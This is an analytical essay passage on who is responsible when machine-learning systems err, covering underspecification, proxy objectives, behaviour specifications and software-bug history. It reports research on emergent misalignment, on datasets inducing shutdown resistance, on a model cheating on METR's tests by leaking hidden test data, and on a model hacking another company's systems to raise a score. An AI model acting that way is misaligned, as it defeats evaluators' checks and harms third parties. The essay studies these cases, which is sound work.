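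The medical results are closer to the lung program. The team trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera that had supplied no training images. The copies differed more from one another on this camera than on the ordinary test. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007) even after the team allowed for the smaller number of photographs from the new camera, 287 against 3,712 in the ordinary test. The team also built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from the genes of mostly British volunteers. The predictors did about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied far more on people outside that group. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

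These numbers come from the systems of 2020 and are now out of date. The reason behind them still applies, because a test cannot distinguish two programs that differ only in ways it does not measure. If the lung company had used another seed, it might have sold a program with the same 94-in-100 record that caught this patient's tumour and missed someone else's.

A producer can use the variation between copies to find errors. On ordinary photographs, two of the ResNet-50 copies gave different labels 16% of the time, and whenever they differ at least one of them must be wrong. A company could train several copies and send a doctor the scans on which they disagree. But comparing outputs would not reveal errors that the copies share. Each ResNet-50 copy was wrong about 24% of the time, and disagreement can account for at most 16 of those 24 points, so both copies gave the same wrong answer on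 at least 8 photographs in every 100.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The lung program does one job, but a producer of a general chatbot has to worry that training it for one job will alter its behaviour in others. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit Truthful AI, reported a case of this. They used fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models 6,000 examples, each a request for computer code followed by code with a security hole. Nothing in the examples marked the code as insecure.

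GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code wrote insecure code, as expected. It also answered questions unrelated to code by saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazis and recommending poison to a user who was fed up with their husband. This effect is called emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a larger set, while GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses a control experiment in which the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course. The broad effect largely disappeared, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

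Betley called the discovery "a totally accidental finding", which matters for what a producer could know. The team had been studying whether models can describe themselves, and the model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. A colleague suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. The alarming answers came when they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. A company that tested the model on coding tasks and checked that it still refused dangerous requests could have missed the problem. In learning theory, a test on requests for code supports conclusions only about requests for code. Once somebody thought of the right questions, though, it was easy to measure how often the model gave alarming answers.

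Boing Boing (2025) quotes Owain Evans, who runs Truthful AI, on a survey his team did before publishing. The team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans's summary gives no figures, and rating a listed result is easier than thinking of it yourself, but the survey is still good evidence that specialists at the time had not predicted the effect.

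Later work made emergent misalignment look less like an anomaly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in any one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, produced broad misalignment. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers had a similar effect. The team traced much of this to a pattern inside the model that they associate with a toxic persona. This pattern sometimes revealed a problem before their ordinary questions did, but only after training had begun.

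Other results suggest that the effect is not uniform. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that a model's susceptibility depends on its size and initial alignment, and that better aligned models deteriorated more. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the behaviour highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. In those experiments, a few good examples appeared to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the apparent improvement came from a difference in response length. So a producer who has read this literature knows that narrow training can have broad side effects, but has no simple rule for predicting which datasets will cause them in which models.

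### Forecasting the side effects

Researchers have since tried to predict such effects from the training data before training the model. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes one method that correctly predicted that a dataset would produce an unintended behaviour, which searches for keywords and related meanings had missed. But the method greatly underestimated how often the behaviour would occur, predicting a rate of 23.2% when the trained model showed 63.4%.

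Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation and that people can predict where it will appear. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity as it processed the training examples and 822 test questions, then calculated how far each question lay from the centre of the training data. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the centre tended to get more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

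The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported results from the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. They also began with datasets already known to cause misalignment. Their measure indicates which questions such data will affect most, but a producer with an innocent-looking dataset first needs to know whether it will cause misalignment at all.

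In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well the effects of training can be predicted. They built a benchmark of over 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure. They tested forecasters on questions about the five most capable models, using datasets that had played no part in building the forecasters. One measure was the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models that were simply asked for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while the team's own forecaster scored 0.80. The team's forecaster has an AI system read the data and rate how strongly and how broadly they encourage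 misbehaviour, then combines the ratings with how common each failure is and how prone the model already was to it.

The forecaster had a squared error of 0.134, where lower is better. The failures appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17. The forecaster therefore has real skill, though less than a producer would want. The benchmark measures failures with multiple-choice questions, which Chen and colleagues describe as a proxy for how a model behaves in open conversation.

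In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for cases that people would not foresee. They searched automatically for small datasets that read like ordinary training material but induce unwanted behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and collected 6,575 of them. Given 64 of the datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly identified, in 63% of trials, a behaviour that the data would induce. Guessing would have given 50%, and a leading AI model managed 86%. The search that produced most of these datasets favoured surprising ones, so the 63% does not show how well researchers would do with a typical dataset. The 86% is compatible with the AI models' poor forecasts in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where the task was to judge whether a failure would increase significantly in one particular model.

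Such surprises also occur outside laboratories. Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills, which turned out after deployment to have made the model more dishonest. A producer that fine-tunes a model today can no longer say, as it could in 2024, that side effects of this general kind are unheard of, but it may still be unable to predict which one its next dataset will cause.

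### What the company knew about the late diagnosis

Before it sold the lung program, the company could know that on scans like those in its test set the program would miss about 6 cancers in 100, and probably no more than 8. If a million patients were scanned and the same share had cancer, it could expect the program to miss about 3,000 tumours. It could not know that this patient's would be one of them. More test scans of the same kind would have made the rate more precise, but would not have identified the next person the program would fail. Whether knowing the rate is enough to make the company blameworthy is a moral question that statistics can't settle.

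If the hospital used a scanner that was missing from the test set, the company did not know the error rate either. But it could have noticed this gap, because it had a list of the scanners in its test. The gap is also easier to fill. Three hundred scans from the new machine, with follow-up to establish who had cancer, would be enough to distinguish an error rate near 1% from one near 20%, since the company would see about 3 errors at the lower rate and 60 at the higher.

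The producer of a chatbot cannot draw up such a list, because users can type anything. The producer can measure how often the model gives a malicious answer to 48 chosen questions, or to 48,000, and the result holds for questions drawn in the same way. To find the malicious answers in the insecure-code experiment, a producer would have needed to include a question about being bored.

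## What has the producer decided when nobody has written out the task?

A producer needs some idea of what a bad answer is before it can test for one. With older software, the specification provides this. Lerch (2023), in *All Agents Created Equal?*, a study of product liability law, mentions a program that sorts numbers into descending order. "Put the numbers in descending order" is more or less its whole specification. It does not specify a method, but anyone can look at a list and tell whether the program has sorted it. Software engineers call a program correct if it gives the specified result for every permitted input, so one badly sorted list shows that it is incorrect.

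### Tasks that people give by example

Nobody has managed to write a sentence that fully specifies the task of recognising tigers. "A large orange cat with black stripes" excludes white tigers and includes a realistic toy. Each correction needs another, so people collect and label pictures instead. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, call systems made this way "under-specified" because they reach a goal without explicit instructions for reaching it. D'Amour and colleagues used almost the same word differently, for a training process that can produce many systems with equal test scores.

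People who cannot state the rule can still judge single answers. Anyone can see that a picture labelled "tiger" shows a zebra, and a later biopsy can show that a scan labelled "healthy" contained a tumour. The lung company can therefore tell when an output is wrong, though only case by case and sometimes a year too late. But it has no standard for calling the program wrong, since everyone expected the program to miss some tumours. Lerch observes that producers of learned systems have to replace correctness, which a program either has or lacks, with a measure of performance, which comes in degrees.

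The hospital loses the kind of manual that the traditional rule relies on. If the program ignored spots under eight millimetres, the hospital could ask a radiologist to look for small ones. It can't work out a similar precaution from the figure of 94 in 100. The company can still write down the conditions of use, such as which makes of scanner it tested. This gives the hospital some control over where it uses the program, but very little over what the program does there.

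The company has still made many decisions. The label "cancer" might mean a tumour that a biopsy confirmed within one year, or within five. It might include slow tumours that would never have made the patient ill. Two companies that choose differently will sell programs that give different results for some patients, and each program may be right by its own labels.

### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps* (2019), Burton, Habli and colleagues gave the name "semantic gap" to the difference between what designers implicitly intend and what they explicitly specify. Every complex machine has such a gap. They think it is much wider for autonomous systems because the surroundings are too varied and changeable to describe in full, the systems themselves are complicated, and they take over decisions that people used to make by judgement, such as how to be considerate at a junction, which nobody had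 to write down for a human driver.

A system can learn from examples what nobody could write out, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty. In their illustration, a car's vision system gives a patch of one video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human viewer, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and a 67% probability of being a road sign. The designers no longer have to specify what a pedestrian looks like, but they now have to show that what the system learned matches what they meant.

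This is hardest where people cannot judge single answers either. AI Clinician, a system that learned from intensive-care records, advises doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It sorts patients into 750 states using 48 measurements and, for each four-hour period, recommends one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. It generally recommends less fluid and more of the drugs than the patients in the records received. Doctors disagree about the right balance, so this might be a mistake or an improvement. Following the advice to find out might be dangerous, so its developers estimated from past records how patients would have fared. To do so, they had to assume that doctors decide only on a patient's present state, ignoring her history and anything not in the electronic record. But a doctor can see that a patient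 is already waterlogged when the recorded numbers suggest giving more fluid.

Burton and colleagues argue that the semantic gap weakens both conditions for blame, control and knowledge. They take control to require that behaviour reflect the person's intentions, which is hard to arrange when a system's makers cannot fully state their intentions. The makers' knowledge is also limited because they can't foresee everything the system will do, and in borderline cases may not know what it should do. For example, drivers sometimes cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, and it is unclear whether a self-driving car should. Burton and colleagues conclude that blame may sometimes be impossible even in principle, but add that negligent ignorance is no excuse.

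Burton and colleagues' version of the control condition is very demanding, since we blame careless drivers for accidents they did not intend. The makers of a driving system also make choices that do reflect their intentions. For example, Burton and colleagues note that makers can restrict a car to certain stretches of motorway, forbid it to overtake, keep it inside a well-mapped part of a city, or check its learned components against other sensors. Each measure makes the car less useful or more expensive. They also suggest that engineers, lawyers and people who know the setting work through simulated borderline cases together, adjusting their judgements and principles until the two agree, a method taken from the philosopher John Rawls. So the producer partly controls how wide the gap is, and can be at fault for leaving it wider than necessary.

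The link to liability is weaker. In English law, an employer usually has to compensate people whom its employees negligently injure, even if the employer itself was careful. A machine cannot be negligent in law, so a victim loses this claim when a company replaces the employee with a machine. The victim can sue the manufacturer, but may have to show that the danger was foreseeable, or the defect already present, when the product left the manufacturer. Burton and colleagues think the semantic gap makes this harder. But the victim loses the claim against the employer because a machine replaced the employee, and would lose it even if the machine had been perfectly specified.

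Engineers have not since closed these gaps. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti describe what is still missing before autonomous AI systems can match the safety assurance of conventional critical systems.

### Driving rules that people wrote and driving rules that a model absorbed

Lerch compares two ways of getting a car to obey traffic law. Engineers who built a research car called Bertha coded the traffic rules explicitly and used them to constrain the car's learned components. In the newer "end-to-end" approach, engineers train a single model on the whole driving task, using data that may come from a human driver.

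Suppose the people in the recordings tend to roll slowly through stop signs when the road is clear. A model that imitates them well will do the same. Nobody at the company decided that the car should break the law, and no line of code contains such a rule. But the company did decide to learn from those drivers, and it could have checked how they behaved at stop signs. If a car with coded rules rolls through, an engineer can compare the code with the rule and find the mistake, or she may find that the code is correct but the specification left something out. Lerch stresses that a program can meet its specification and still be unsafe, so a specification doesn't guarantee that the producer thought of everything.

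Lerch worries about the incentives this creates. Courts often judge a design by weighing the danger of a flaw against the cost of removing it. A coding mistake is usually cheap to fix once found, so a company that codes its safety rules must in practice get them right. A company that trains a model has no such code to examine, and may only need to show that it tested enough. He calls this an "escape to approximations" and fears it will lower standards. As a rule of thumb, he proposes that producers explicitly code any behaviour the law guarantees. German traffic law, for example, requires a self-driving vehicle to put itself into a state of minimal risk if it could only continue by breaking traffic rules.

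One objection is that ordinary brakes sometimes fail, and nobody expects them to be perfect. Lerch replies that correct code, unlike perfect brakes, is usually affordable. His proposal still guarantees less than it seems to, because a coded rule to stop at every stop sign works only when the car recognises the sign, and recognising signs is a task like recognising tigers. The rule does ensure that the car will not have learned to ignore a sign it has recognised.

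### When the objective is a poor stand-in

A producer that cannot write out the task still has to choose something for training to maximise or minimise. The lung company chose to minimise the average distance between the program's scores and the right answers. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 scans show cancer. A program that scores every scan 0 has an average distance of 0.05 and finds no cancers. A program that finds all 500 but raises 600 false alarms has an average distance of 0.06. By the company's own objective, the useless program is better. The company can repair this by counting each missed cancer ten times, which raises the useless program's figure to 0.5. But then it has decided that one missed cancer matters as much as ten false alarms, and a patient could fairly ask it to justify that number.

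A stand-in that looks sensible can still go wrong. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra help managing their illnesses. Its designers used past health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs. As a result, Black patients were sicker than the White patients whom the algorithm treated the same way. Hilbert reports that tools of this type affect roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. That figure covers all such tools, not just the one in which researchers found the bias.

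Patients with the same need can have different costs, because cost depends on how much care a person manages to get. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $7,000. A program that predicts cost will rank the first patient higher, even if its predictions are exactly right. More data would not have helped, and an ordinary test set would not have shown the problem, because it records cost as well. The designers meant no harm, according to Hilbert, but unpredictable learning did not cause the problem. They could have discovered it before training anything, by asking whether equally sick people cost the same.

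Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system may learn the best possible behaviour for the reward its designers chose even though that reward does not fully specify the real purpose. For example, a video app can reward its recommender for the time people spend watching. Its users presumably want videos worth watching, and long viewing is weak evidence that they got them.

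The same trouble affects attempts to measure what a system can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR set the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Programs scored many of the attempts, and the model often found ways to pass without solving the problem. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

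| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle interval extends beyond five working years. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

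The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty because one measures how often the model passed the tests and the other how often it did the work the tests were meant to check. METR could tell the two apart only because people had looked at the attempts and knew what the task's writers meant. It also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so whoever writes the task has some influence over this. If a producer trained a model on such a score without checking the attempts, it would reward answers obtained by cheating as much as those obtained honestly. METR's post does not establish that GPT-5.6 Sol learned to cheat in this way.

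### Hilbert's layers

Hilbert disputes the claim that nobody is responsible for what learning systems do. Machine learning, he argues, cannot begin until somebody chooses what to optimise, even when the method is called unsupervised. Large language models, for example, start by learning to predict the next piece of text, a goal that people picked as a useful proxy. People make further choices at every later stage, so an output combines the intentions of many people. He divides the choices into five layers, which fit the lung program as follows.

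| Layer | What people choose | In the lung case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The objective | The company trains for scores close to the right answer |
| 1 | Data, design and later adjustments | The company picks fifty thousand scans and labels them |
| 2 | Setting, users and safeguards | The hospital lets a low score stand without a second reader |
| 3 | The particular request | A technician submits this patient's scan |
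| 4 | Supervision after release | Somebody does or doesn't check for missed cancers |

Hilbert, who has American lawsuits in mind, proposes that courts trace an outcome back through the layers and judge each party by how specific its intentions were and what it could foresee. The chain would break only if a system replaced its goals with new ones that nobody could trace to human input, and he thinks no existing system can do this.

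He is right that somebody always made choices, and this counts against any version of Matthias's argument on which nobody's choices shaped the machine's behaviour. Whether choosing an objective amounts to choosing the behaviour varies from case to case, but for the health-risk algorithm it nearly does. Doing well at the objective meant giving low scores to sick patients who had cost little, and the designers could have worked this out on paper.

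The 50 image classifiers from the previous section had the same objective and the same data, yet they behaved very differently on pixelated photographs because their random seeds differed. Someone chose the seeds, but only by letting a computer use some arbitrary numbers rather than others. In the insecure-code experiment, presenting the code as course material removed most of the misalignment without changing the objective. Hilbert can place that difference at Layer 1, in the choice of data, but the people who chose the data had no idea what effect it would have.

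Hilbert answers this kind of worry with a die. The maker of a fair die chooses its six equal sides, though not which face comes up, and so is responsible for the risks that come with them. In his example, a die causes damage if the same number comes up five times in a row, and he puts the chance at 0.01%. That is roughly right for one number named in advance, but for any number it is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. A die is so simple that anybody can correct the figure, and a manufacturer could print it on the box. No one can do the same kind of calculation for a chatbot. Hilbert cites an estimate that a single request to GPT-4 could take about 10⁶⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different forms. A chatbot's producer set up the process that fixed the odds but doesn't know most of them.

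Hilbert also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny that you intend the means you take to your end. But the poison recommendations from the model trained on insecure code and the racial bias in the health-care system were side effects, not means to anything the experimenters or designers wanted. Whether we blame people for side effects depends largely on whether they could have expected them. Hilbert accepts this when he says that liability requires only that people's decisions made a category of output a foreseeable risk. He thus adopts the looser reading of the knowledge condition, on which a producer need not foresee the particular harm, but the layers contain no argument against the stricter reading.

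He goes further and claims that unexpected behaviour in pursuit of a human goal "deepens" responsibility. His example is a GPT model whose operators had switched off its safety controls and told it only to score well on a security test. It broke into an unaffiliated company's systems to improve its score. The operators do seem more responsible than usual here, because they removed the safeguards and set the goal without adequate limits. But if someone sets a goal with sensible limits and the system breaks them in a way nobody could expect, setting the goal does not by itself make that person more responsible.

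More exactly, the chain of choices establishes what Duff calls answerability, which means that someone at each layer can fairly be asked to explain a choice. The health-care designers would have had a poor explanation, though in other cases an explanation can clear the person who gives it.

### Documents that describe how a model should behave

Chatbot producers have begun to publish long descriptions of the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The Model Spec covers, among other things, what a model should do when instructions conflict, how it should handle risky requests, and how honest it should be. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the current version of its own document in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes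 itself as an account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour that plays a crucial role in training.

Neither model looks up its document and carries it out line by line. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce artificial training data and rank possible responses. Training then adjusts the weights towards responses that fit the text better, but it never guarantees that they will fit. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, accordingly call OpenAI's document a "north star", and the company has built tests to measure how closely its models follow it.

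This alone does not stop the documents from being specifications. Programmers write code to meet a specification, sometimes get it wrong, and test the result against it. The sorting program's one-sentence specification is still a specification if the program has a mistake in it. A specification has to provide a standard for checking behaviour, and a rule such as Anthropic's ban on helping with biological weapons does so. If the model gives that help, its output is wrong by the company's own published standard, whatever happened in training.

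Much of the rest is harder to check. Anthropic also wants Claude to be "genuinely helpful" and broadly ethical, and careful readers could disagree about whether a reply was either. Anthropic accepted this deliberately. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had trouble applying the instructions in the 2023 version to situations they did not mention, which is another example of the semantic gap. Anthropic responded by explaining its reasons, because it wanted models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* quotes the company. The change may well improve behaviour in unforeseen cases, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to prove that a particular reply departed from the document.

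When ordinary software departs from its specification, a programmer can look for the faulty line, correct it and, if the program is small enough, prove that it now behaves as specified. The producer of a chatbot that departs from these documents can train the model further and measure it again, but the further training may have side effects. The documents are also poor manuals, because a business that builds a service on Claude can learn from the constitution what Anthropic is aiming for, but not how often the model will fall short or on which requests.

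A producer that publishes such a document still gives up the excuse that nobody had decided what the model should do, at least on the points the document covers. Lerch notes that in product liability a company's blueprints act as a standard it has imposed on itself, which can be stricter than what the public expects. If courts treated behaviour documents like blueprints, every departure could count against the producer. The companies' wording leaves room to resist this, since a north star is something to steer by, and Anthropic concedes that its constitution is "no doubt flawed in many ways". But a company that has written that its model must never help anyone make a biological weapon cannot later claim that the matter was undecided. It has to argue that it tried to get the behaviour it wanted and that its efforts were good enough.

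Behaviour documents leave out what a system is trained to optimise. Gilbert and colleagues proposed that designers record this in "Reward Reports", along with which other measures they considered, why they chose this one, and when they will reconsider it. The proposal was mainly about reinforcement learning but was meant to apply more widely. A company can sincerely publish its intentions while training its system on something else. The designers of the health-risk algorithm could have honestly written that the sickest patients should get help first, but a Reward Report would have required them to state that they were using cost as their measure.

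## Is a learning system's poor behaviour any different from an ordinary software bug?

Matthias's argument depends on a contrast with ordinary software, whose errors he thinks people can always trace to a programmer and correct. If hand-written programs also go wrong in ways that nobody foresaw or could have found in time, learning has changed less than he claims, and we should judge the lung company as we judge the producers of ordinary software.

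A bug is a mistake in a program's code or design that makes it depart from what its makers meant it to do. The word is older than computers. Thomas Edison used it in the 1870s for small faults that turned up while he was developing an invention. In 1947 the operators of Harvard's Mark II computer found a moth in one of its relays and taped it into their logbook as the "first actual case of bug being found", a joke that relied on engineers already calling faults bugs.

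Software engineers distinguish between the programmer's mistake, the fault it leaves in the code, and the failure that occurs when the code runs. Suppose a programmer types ">" where she needed "≥", so that her sorting program drops one of any two equal numbers. The fault stays in the code until someone changes it, but the program fails only on lists with a repeated number. A company could test the program on thousands of lists without repeats and never notice the fault. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) defines a software bug as a problem that makes what the developers built differ from what they were required to build.

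### Hand-written programs surprise their producers too

Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 585 years. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

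Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot even confirm that failures are extremely rare. Engineers who build flight controls for airliners aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, being 95% confident of meeting that target would take three billion hours of running the software without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. They argued that this works only if the versions fail independently, which testing cannot establish at such low rates either. The identically trained image classifiers discussed earlier had a similar problem, since two copies often gave the same wrong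 answer.

Proof is an alternative to testing for ordinary software. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof took years of work for a program of under 10,000 lines, and it could not show that the specification described the right behaviour.

The fault often lies in the specification. Kästner, Kang and Apel argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that software engineers have always worked with weak or wrong specifications. Their standard example is a telephone system with call forwarding and call waiting. Each feature works when tested alone, but when a second call arrives on a busy line, both apply, and neither specification settles which one should handle the call. They also describe a house with an automatic heater, ceiling fan and window opener, where the fan can blow warm air towards an open window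 even though each device works as intended. To predict this, the developers would have to understand the room as well as the devices.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 shows how badly a hand-written program can surprise its producer. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold the machine to hospitals to treat cancer with a beam of electrons. It used a weak beam for shallow tumours. For deeper ones, it fired a beam about a hundred times as strong at a metal target, which turned the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, the patient would receive a massive overdose. Earlier models had separate circuits and mechanical devices, called hardware interlocks, that prevented this whatever the computer did. On the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software instead.

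Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she needed "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and finished within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Because of a fault in the code, the software missed her correction, and the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual hardly explained. The machine often stopped over trivial problems, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient received a second dose and died some months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same fault caused another patient's fatal overdose there.

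AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure, but the hospital's physicist did so with the operator's help, after working out that it happened only when she made the correction quickly. As a first remedy, AECL told hospitals to pull the cursor key off the keyboard and tape over the switch beneath it.

A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software checked the equipment's position only when a stored number was not zero. While the operator set up the machine, the program repeatedly added one to this number. The number could not go above 255, so every 256th addition reset it to zero. If the operator pressed a button at that instant, the software skipped the check. The correction was to set the number to a fixed value other than zero instead of adding to it.

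A defender of AECL could have used almost every excuse in Matthias's argument. Nobody predicted these overdoses, the operators could not have prevented them, and each depended on a rare sequence of events inside a machine that usually worked. The Tyler fault was also present in an earlier model, where hardware interlocks had stopped it from hurting anyone, so years of apparently safe use had not revealed it. AECL left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis because it assumed that testing had dealt with them. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although it couldn't reproduce the fault. It modified the machine and claimed that the changes made it at least 100,000 times safer, but the accidents in Texas followed.

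So Matthias is wrong that people can always find and fix errors in ordinary programs. Still, the Tyler and Yakima faults were in particular pieces of code, and once investigators knew where to look, they could explain each overdose step by step. Leveson and Turner warned against looking only at those faults. They thought that any complex program can behave unexpectedly, and that AECL should have designed a machine that stayed safe when this happened.

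The Horizon accounting system, which Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, showed shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on its figures or similar evidence. In the first volume of its final report (July 2025), the public inquiry found that some Post Office staff knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

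### "Bug" as an excuse

In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed bugs among four barriers to holding people accountable for the harm that computers do. She adopted Joel Feinberg's view that someone is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. A company that calls an error a bug admits that its product caused the harm but suggests that its own actions were not faulty. Since every large program has bugs, having one does not show that anybody was careless. People then accept the harm as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable".

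A program may inevitably have some bugs, but it doesn't follow that any particular bug was inevitable, or that the machine had to be able to kill someone when one appeared. AECL could have kept the interlocks even though it could not have removed every fault from its code.

Nissenbaum returned to the subject with three co-authors in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). They observe that technology changes which errors are excusable. Better debugging tools, for example, can make an error that once seemed unavoidable look negligent. They think machine learning has instead made more errors excusable. Calling an error a bug may once have been an obvious way to dodge blame, but some errors now do come with the statistical method, and experts might even call them features. A model that gets everything right is suspicious, because it has probably overfitted.

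Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs that well in use, its developers can describe every wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they told people to expect. If it performs much worse, they can still excuse the errors by blaming a "bug" rather than their own negligence or a change in the kind of patients being diagnosed.

A hospital can test one of these excuses by counting the cancers the lung program misses. If the program really misses 6 in 100, the chance of it missing 12 or more of 100 cancers is under 2%. A hospital that counts 12 therefore has good reason to doubt the company's claim that the errors are the expected ones. But the hospital cannot tell from the count alone whether the company is at fault, since it may have bought a different scanner that caused the extra misses.

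### Errors that need no mistake

Kästner and colleagues, like Lerch, observe that engineers judge a learned model by its overall performance, so one wrong prediction is not obviously a bug. They illustrate the effect on blame with a system that captions photographs. One model lists the objects in the picture, another writes sentences about them, and a third picks the best sentence. Given a photograph of a decorative cake made of nappies, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first model had detected a blender with low confidence, the second had written a silly sentence about it, and the third had chosen that sentence despite the low confidence. All three contributed, but their developers expected each of them to make some errors. With ordinary components, the engineers could have found the one at fault by comparing each output with its specification.

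Some researchers have instead broadened the definition of a bug. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, counts as a bug any imperfection in the data, the learning program or the software framework that makes a system differ from what is required. This definition is sensible, but under it, whether a missed tumour reveals a bug depends on whether the program was required to find 94 cancers in 100 or all of them, as in the dispute between the company and the hospital.

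Repair also differs. Corrected code stays corrected until someone changes it or something it depends on, while retraining can change every weight in a network, so it can fix one case and break another. Among the image classifiers, two equally accurate copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs. Replacing one with the other could therefore correct at most about 8 in every 100, and it would break as many as it corrected, leaving the accuracy score unchanged.

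Fixing an ordinary program can also create new bugs, so engineers rerun old tests after each change. But they can usually see which parts of the program depend on the line they altered, and concentrate on those.

### One missed tumour, four explanations

The late diagnosis in the lung case could have several causes, and we would judge the company differently for each. Suppose its engineers obtain the patient's scan and try to find out why the program gave it a low score.

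The engineers might find a coding mistake. Perhaps the hospital's scanner stores dark and light the other way round, and the code that prepares the image didn't reverse them. The engineers can check this by preparing the scan correctly and running the system on it again. If the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, they have found an ordinary bug that has little to do with learning.

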